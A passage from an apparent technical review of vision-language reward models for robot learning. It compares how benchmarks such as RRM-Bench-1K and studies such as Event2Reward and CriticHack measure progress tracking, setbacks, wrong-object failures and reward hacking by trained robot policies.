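| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

The progress reward improved the policy about two thirds as much as the simulator's reward did. But each row comes from one training run, and repeated evaluations of the same policy varied by one to four points. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so the test could hardly separate a good reward model from a mediocre one.

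Training on robot data changed the models only modestly. The progress model chose the exact labelled step in 13.9% of cases, compared with 13.1% for the original Qwen3-VL, and came within 0.2 of the label in 51% of cases, up from 42%. Because the labels measure elapsed time, some of the disagreement may come from errors in the labels.

### Labels for the moment when something goes wrong

Robometer learns that a failed video is worse than a successful one, but not when it went wrong. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, mark those moments in real recordings. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the frames after the drop must score lower than both the frame before it and the frame after the recovery. For a dropped-cup frame with score p, the loss is

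max(0, p − min(p_before, p_recovered) + m)²

where m is the margin by which it should score lower. With scores of 0.60 before the drop, 0.58 after it and 0.55 after the recovery, and a margin of 0.1, the loss is 0.13² = 0.017. It reaches zero once the dropped-cup frame scores 0.45 or less. Other rules cover stalls and drops without recovery. Successful videos keep their time labels, which set the overall scale. When the researchers trained a model on the relations alone, its scores barely varied within a video, so they gave the policy almost no guidance.

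To isolate the effect of these labels, Nie and colleagues trained three reward models from the same starting point and used each to train policies on four simulated tasks. Average success over training was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with added comparisons of whole videos and 36.7% with marked events. Comparing whole videos had improved Robometer's rankings, but it did not improve the policies here.

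Event2Reward trains policies with the task's own success reward plus potential-based shaping from the predicted progress. On 40 simulated tasks, its success rate averaged 62.5%, compared with 48.0% for Robometer and 44.4% for the sparse reward alone. The policies were learned corrections to a frozen π0.5. Success rates on a real robot after 30 minutes of training were as follows:

| Reward | Three insertion tasks | Three other tasks |
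|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer, added to sparse | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward, added to sparse | 60.0% | 90.0% |

The researchers first adapted Robometer and Event2Reward to each real task using five successful and five flawed attempts. Marking the events in the flawed attempts added only about a minute of work per task. The general training set took much more work to prepare because people and GPT-5.6 Sol annotated its recordings separately.

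*Yuheng* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains its model on labels for what the robot has achieved instead of elapsed time, which halved the error per frame. The model receives several frames from one demonstration, each with a progress value set by the user, and estimates which of them a new image resembles. If the values are 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, and the model gives the two middle frames probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. The user can therefore decide how much credit each stage deserves, which an instruction does not specify. With only 16,321 recordings, the 4-billion-parameter version beat Robometer on the paper's own benchmark.

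### Failed examples take the place of undesired text

The driving rewards in CARLA included a sentence about an undesired outcome, colliding cars, but none of these robot models has a separate input for such text. Their developers instead use training examples to teach the models what to avoid, and each kind of example covers only some mistakes. A rewound video can show lost progress but never a broken glass, because every frame comes from a successful attempt. A shortened video shows a robot that stops too soon. Pairing a video with a different instruction can teach the model to give no reward for handling the wrong object, but if the new instruction concerns a completely different scene, the model can reject the pairing without checking details.

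This may be why wrong objects remain a problem. RoboReward made this mistake in Liang and colleagues' experiment even though its training included instructions that almost matched the behaviour shown. In CriticHack, Robometer's rewards led policies to open the wrong drawer more often. Chen, Harrison and colleagues measured how strongly scores favoured the right instruction among 20 candidates. Its average share was 0.42 for TOPReward and 0.15 for Robometer, compared with 0.05 if all 20 scored equally, so training on robot videos gave Robometer no advantage over TOPReward on this test.

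A user could include a prohibition in the instruction, such as "without touching the glass". RoboReward's criteria would in principle lower the grade for violating the prohibition, provided the video shows the contact. A progress score is less suitable because it measures only how much of the task is done, so it can still end near 1 if the robot knocks over the glass and then completes the task.

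### Training from scratch on 75 tasks

Most of the successful policies above had learned from demonstrations before they practised. In *RoboStep*, Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead trained policies from scratch on 75 simulated tasks and compared the visual rewards with the benchmarks' hand-designed ones. These policies received the simulator's exact state.

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
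| Benchmarks' own rewards | 67.0% |
| Sparse, for success only | 8.8% |
| RoboReward | 8.1% |
| *Large Reward Models*, progress | 6.5% |
| TOPReward | 4.5% |
| Robometer | 4.4% |
| RoboStep, VLM checks each step | 49.0% |
| RoboStep, simulator checks each step | 58.8% |

None of the four general reward models did better than the sparse reward. An untrained policy moves almost at random, which looks nothing like the recordings these models learned from. Small differences between random movements are also hard to score. The results of Robometer and RoboReward on real arms therefore depend on a starting policy that already does roughly the right thing. Robometer sped up learning from scratch on the two simulated tasks mentioned earlier, but Liang and colleagues had trained that version on videos from the same simulator.

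RoboStep uses a VLM only to judge from images whether the current step of a task is complete. A language model divides the task into steps and writes a dense reward for each, computed from exact state, much as in Text2Reward. When the VLM judges a step complete, the agent gets a one-time bonus and the next step's reward takes over. The policy also receives the number of the current step. RoboStep outperforms the purely visual models, but the comparison is not like for like because most of its guidance comes from state-based rewards. On tasks with cloth and fluids, where exact rules are awkward to write, the VLM's checks gave better results than the simulator's.

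Accepting an incomplete step lowered success much more than rejecting a completed one. In a test with artificial mistakes, success was 94% when every check was correct, 66% when the checker rejected 30% of completed steps, and 22% when it accepted 30% of incomplete ones. After a wrong rejection the agent can try again, but a wrong acceptance gives it the bonus and moves it on to a step it isn't ready for.

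## Tests of what text-conditioned robot rewards give credit for

Most tests in the previous section used successful demonstrations, in which the robot's movements, the elapsed time and the state of the task all advance together. A reward model can do well on these videos by following any of the three. To separate them, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark of 1,117 videos of real robots. (Robometer is by a different Liang.) Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures arose naturally. The videos cover 52 tasks and five types of robot, with up to three cameras per attempt.

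The benchmark compares 27 reward models. Nineteen were made for robots, including RoboReward, Robometer and TOPReward. Seven are general VLMs, and the other is Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

### Four cases that successful demonstrations leave out

Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame and marked when the robot achieved or lost something the instruction required. A program turned these marks into a reference score from 0 to 1, which falls when the robot undoes its own work. The benchmark then groups the difficult videos into four sets:

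- **Motion without effect.** A robot makes the movement of watering a plant, but the plant gets no water. Of nine models whose scores the paper plots for this video, six kept or raised their score afterwards.
- **Wrong object or destination.** A robot releases a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to its maximum.
- **An achievement later lost.** A robot putting books back knocks over the whole shelf, so the reference score drops to 0. Five of nine models dropped to almost 0 as well, but two ended with a higher score than before the accident.
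- **A result the camera does not show.** A robot puts a bottle opener in a drawer while its wrist camera faces the drawer front. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the attempt 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from the wrist camera.

### Rising and falling F1

Liang, Lin and colleagues measured how well a reward follows the task by checking whether each model's score moved in the same direction as a reference score over one-second steps. They used the 17,381 steps in which the reference score changed and counted an unchanged model score as a miss.

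Falling precision is the share of a model's predicted falls that are real, and falling recall is the share of real falls that the model registers. Falling F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

RoboReward-4B detected roughly 75 of the 1,702 real falls, a recall of 0.044. Its precision was 0.209, which gives a falling F1 of 0.07. Rising F1, the same measure for rises, is not very informative because 90% of the changes are rises. A program that always answers "rising" gets a rising F1 of 0.95 and a falling F1 of 0.

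| Model | Correlation with elapsed time | Rising F1 | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.111 | 0.503 | 0.182 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 |
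| GPT-6.1 Sol, two frames per query | – | 0.93 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video per query | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 |
| Elapsed time alone | 1.00 | 0.95 | – | 0 | 0 |

No model tracks setbacks reliably. GPT-6.1 Sol has the best falling F1, at 0.366, but misses three quarters of the falls when it receives the whole video at once. When it receives two frames at a time, it catches more falls but also raises more false alarms. The other six general VLMs show the same trade-off. TOPReward detects half of the falls only because it predicts them often. Its precision is 0.111, barely above the 0.098 that random guessing would achieve.

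RoboReward's score stayed the same in 73% of the steps. The model gives only five grades and was trained to judge finished episodes, so scoring an attempt second by second is harder than the task it was built for.

How the reference is built also lowers these figures. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, when the reference removes partial credit it assigned during the attempt. The test counts a model as wrong for showing no fall there, even if the model never assigned that credit. Only 66 falls, from seven attempts, follow the loss of something the robot had achieved. Robometer registered 55% of these, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none, but seven attempts are too few for a firm ranking.

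### A clock passes the usual test

Researchers commonly check a progress score by measuring its correlation with elapsed time in successful videos. This check can mislead when the robot loses progress partway through. Suppose it drops an object in the third second, picks it up again and completes the task.

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True progress | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
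| Clock | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

In a video with a setback, a reward model that correctly tracks progress can have a rank correlation of 0.9 with time, while a reward that only measures elapsed time has a correlation of 1. Scoring models by this correlation therefore penalises them for correctly registering setbacks. In videos without setbacks, the score can't distinguish a perfect reward model from a clock.

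RoboReward shows the same gap, with one of the highest correlations among the robot models but the lowest falling F1. In 75% of attempts that included a setback or ended unfinished, Robometer's score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the reference, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. The difference between the two correlations was usually small, however.

### Choosing among finished attempts

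The same models do much better at judging whole attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues checked on 28 tasks how often the attempt a model gave the highest final score was also the most complete. This happened in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for both Flora-Rewarder and Jev 1.14. TOPReward reached 38%, below the 44% expected from random choice.

Final scores can also be used to filter attempts. Among the 10% of attempts with the highest final scores, all were complete when Robometer did the scoring and 93% were when RoboReward did, compared with 47% expected from a random selection. RoboReward can therefore help select training data even though its scores hardly reflect setbacks.

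A model with a good falling F1 can still give failed attempts high final scores. In 34 failed attempts, the robot moved without effect or used the wrong object or destination. The researchers counted how many of these reached the median final score of completed attempts at the same task. The share was 3% for Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer, 56% for TOPReward and 50% for VLAC-Cut, which was the best of the robot models at detecting falls from a single camera.

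A reward used to choose among finished attempts only has to rank a fixed set of videos correctly, so errors in the reward partway through an attempt don't matter. If one attempt in 100 earns an undeserved high score, a filter that keeps the best ten wastes one place, but a policy trained on the same reward can learn to repeat that attempt until it becomes its usual behaviour. Liang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the harder a policy optimises a reward, the more faithful that reward must be to the task.

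### Wrong-object failures grow alongside success

The drawer experiment in *CriticHack* shows this difference. Luo, Xu and colleagues trained policies on scores from Robometer, whose weights stayed fixed, and the rates of success and of opening the wrong drawer each rose by more than 10 percentage points. With RoboReward-8B, success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand because it scored a randomly chosen success from the initial policy above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most of those failures were easy to tell from successes. It scored a success above a failure in which the robot opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time.

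A simple model of training explains why this is enough to cause harm. Suppose training maximises the reward r but penalises the policy for moving away from its initial behaviour, with a penalty of strength β. The best policy then changes the probability of each attempt τ as follows:

p_new(τ) ∝ p_old(τ) × exp(r(τ) / β)

The table applies this formula to the drawer task with β = 0.5, using each outcome's average Robometer score. The average for other failures follows from the overall average of 0.32.

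| Outcome | Share before training | Average score | Share × exp(score / 0.5) | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer opened | 17% | 0.64 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer opened, task failed | 14% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 0.98 | 47% |

After training, the measured shares were 27% for success and 25% for the wrong drawer. Both shares grew as low-scoring failures declined, so a rising success rate can't rule out this kind of reward hacking.

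Luo, Xu and colleagues used the same model of training to predict the outcome of a second task, stacking a red cube while a similar cube lay nearby. The robot's initial policy chose a cube by its position, so each wrong stack took the place of a right one. They predicted that training would favor wrong stacks in one of three set-ups, where the reward averaged 0.67 for wrong stacks and 0.55 for right ones. Training in that set-up raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. In the other two, it fell from 18% to 0.

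Before training, a user can check the reward by recording the initial policy's attempts, labelling the outcomes, and seeing whether attempts with the wrong object score higher than the attempts they would replace. The prediction from this check was correct in all nine studies, and in seven of them it was made in advance. The check took between 120 and 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run.

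### Remedies for wrong objects and destinations

Luo, Xu and colleagues tried scoring the video against a second instruction that named the wrong drawer and subtracting the result, much as ZSRM compares a goal text with alternatives, but the difference ranked wrong-drawer failures above successes. The second instruction could not help because Robometer detected that a drawer had opened but not which one. Setting the reward to zero whenever an object not named in the instruction moved also failed, because successful attempts often nudged the other drawers.

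Editing the scene worked. After each simulated attempt, a program returned every object not named in the instruction to its initial position, re-rendered the frames and had Robometer score them. The average score for opening the wrong drawer fell from 0.61 to 0.19. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. In the stacking set-up that had gone wrong, success rose from 19% to 82% and wrong stacks disappeared. On a real arm, policies trained this way in simulation opened the wrong drawer and failed in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores.

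The remedy requires training in a simulator that can move objects back. It also wouldn't catch the right object in the wrong place, because the named object stays where the robot left it. Results on RRM-Bench-1K suggest that this weakness is equally serious. General VLMs registered 0% to 6% of the falls after a placement at a wrong destination when they saw the whole video, and 4% to 35% when they saw two frames at a time. Those rates are barely higher than the rates at which they predict falls in general. Robometer reacted more clearly, but no robot model registered more than half of these falls. Liang, Lin and colleagues propose checking the destination against the instruction as a separate step, but did not test this.

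*D&A* (2026) takes a related approach by separating description from judgement. One step lists the objects in the scene, using the video and the instruction. A VLM that isn't shown the instruction then describes what the robot did, and a final step assesses the description against the task. The instruction is withheld from the VLM so that it doesn't bias the description toward success. This may help detect when the robot puts an object in the wrong place, provided the description mentions where the object ended up.

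### Falling labels for mistakes and recovery

ReWiND taught its model to recognize lost progress by playing successful videos backward, but a dropped cup does not look like a reversed grasp. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead labels real mistakes. Its dataset, ReSTEP, has 3,156 recordings of a robot handling parcels or scanning and storing medicine bottles. All of them end in success, but in 263 the robot first makes a mistake, such as grasping nothing or dropping an object, and then recovers.

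The progress label rises steadily within each stage of the task and falls during a mistake. If progress was v before a mistake lasting L frames, and had been rising by α per frame, it falls by

β = min(α, v / L)

per frame. Afterwards it rises just fast enough to reach the planned value at the end of the stage. Take a stage of 40 frames in which progress should go from 0.2 to 0.6, so α = 0.01. A mistake after 20 frames, when progress is 0.4, lasts 10 frames. The label falls to 0.3, then rises by 0.03 per frame over the last 10. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so dropping a bottle quickly costs less than fumbling with it slowly.

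REMORA keeps a memory of earlier frames and predicts probabilities for 201 levels of progress. Similar images can belong to different stages, so the probabilities may have two peaks, for instance at 0.3 and 0.7. The median can jump between the peaks when the probabilities shift slightly, so REMORA uses the peak closest to its previous estimate. The estimate can still fall if the old peak disappears.

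On the bottle task, where 25 of 120 test recordings contained mistakes, this rule cut the average error from 0.060 to 0.033 compared with taking the median. It did not help on parcels, where only one of 196 test recordings contained a mistake. SARM, an earlier progress model trained on the same falling labels, had a slightly larger error on bottles (0.035) but ranked the frames better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.96. Wang, Niu and colleagues did not train either model without the falling labels, and they did not train policies on the scores.

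The Event2Reward experiment in the previous section is better evidence that labelling setbacks helps, since marking events nearly doubled average policy success compared with time labels alone. VLAC-Cut, which also learned from recordings with failures and recoveries, has the best falling F1 among the robot models with one camera. But it does poorly on lost achievements, which suggests that such training does not cover every kind of setback equally.

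### Missing views and extra cameras

Some attempts in RRM-Bench-1K were recorded by one camera that shows the result and another that doesn't. Switching to the second camera lowered the average of rising and falling F1 for 24 of 26 models, by up to 0.13.

In 22 videos, the camera showed none of the task. Given two frames at a time, six of the seven general VLMs still reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps. The prompt made them choose between "closer" and "further", so they couldn't decline to answer. When they saw the whole video and could repeat a score, they kept it nearly constant, which is sensible, but the test counted this as an error. None of the 27 models could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a user who trains a policy on their scores can't tell a failed attempt from one that the camera missed.

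Adding cameras helped some models. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for "falling" rose from 0.348 to 0.514 when it compared two moments using all three views instead of one. It also did better this way than with a majority vote over its three single-view answers. With whole videos, all four general VLMs in this comparison did better with the majority vote than with all three views together. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one picture, did not improve with the added views.

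Four versions of Robo-Dopamine, a model that compares the states before and after a change, gained 0.07 to 0.10 in the average of the two F1 scores when given extra cameras. The single-camera test may have exaggerated that gain because it filled all three of the model's camera inputs with the same image. Changing which camera came first also changed some of the models' answers, so extra cameras don't remove the dependence on viewpoint.

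### Spilled nuts and a lid that hits the bowl

A robot can complete a task in an unacceptable way. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared three reward models (ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Robo-Dopamine) with people who watched real robots and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. For picking and placing objects, the models agreed with people on which of two attempts was better in 72% to 77% of pairs. For using tools, they agreed in only 52% to 62% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

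The researchers added up each model's scores over all frames, so a robot that got halfway early could outscore one that finished late. This may explain some of the disagreement, but it doesn't affect their individual examples. When a robot poured nuts onto a plate and spilled some beside it, ReWiND's and GVL's scores kept rising. In another video, all three models gave high rewards when a lid hit a bowl, even though the instruction told the robot to put the lid down without hitting the bowl.

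Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to a lack of bad behaviour in the training data. Missing information about touch or force can't fully explain them, because people judged the attempts correctly without it. They then added examples of failures to GVL's prompt. Written descriptions of common failures made little difference, but videos of them improved GVL's agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing.

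Pouring and tool use needed more detailed examples. Adding a score for every frame of the failed attempt improved agreement on these tasks by about 10%. The scores came from asking GVL ten times and keeping an answer that ranked two attempts the same way a person had. The examples came from the same tasks as the test videos, so a user with a new task might see less benefit.

### The same video under a reworded instruction

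A reward should not change when the user says the same thing in other words. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* with 2,390 recordings of real robots and 21,673 verified paraphrases of their instructions. The paraphrases replaced words, changed the sentence structure or switched between describing an action and describing its goal.

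Rewording alone could substantially change the progress score for an identical video and even turn a failure into a success. The problem was widespread in both proprietary and open VLMs, and it worsened as the wording moved further from the original. Larger models and explicit reasoning did not reliably reduce it. Reward models trained on robot recordings were much more stable.

If a user trains a policy with one fixed sentence, the reward stays consistent during training, but the result may depend on a lucky choice of words. The problem is worse for a policy that learns from many instructions, because the same behaviour can earn different rewards under sentences that mean the same thing.

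Training on paraphrases is the most direct remedy, and it has already helped ReWiND rank attempts correctly. *reWordBench* reports a similar benefit for reward models that score only text. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores also made them more robust to other changes in their input. Stable scores can still be wrong. For example, a model whose scores don't depend on which drawer the instruction names would easily pass a paraphrase test.
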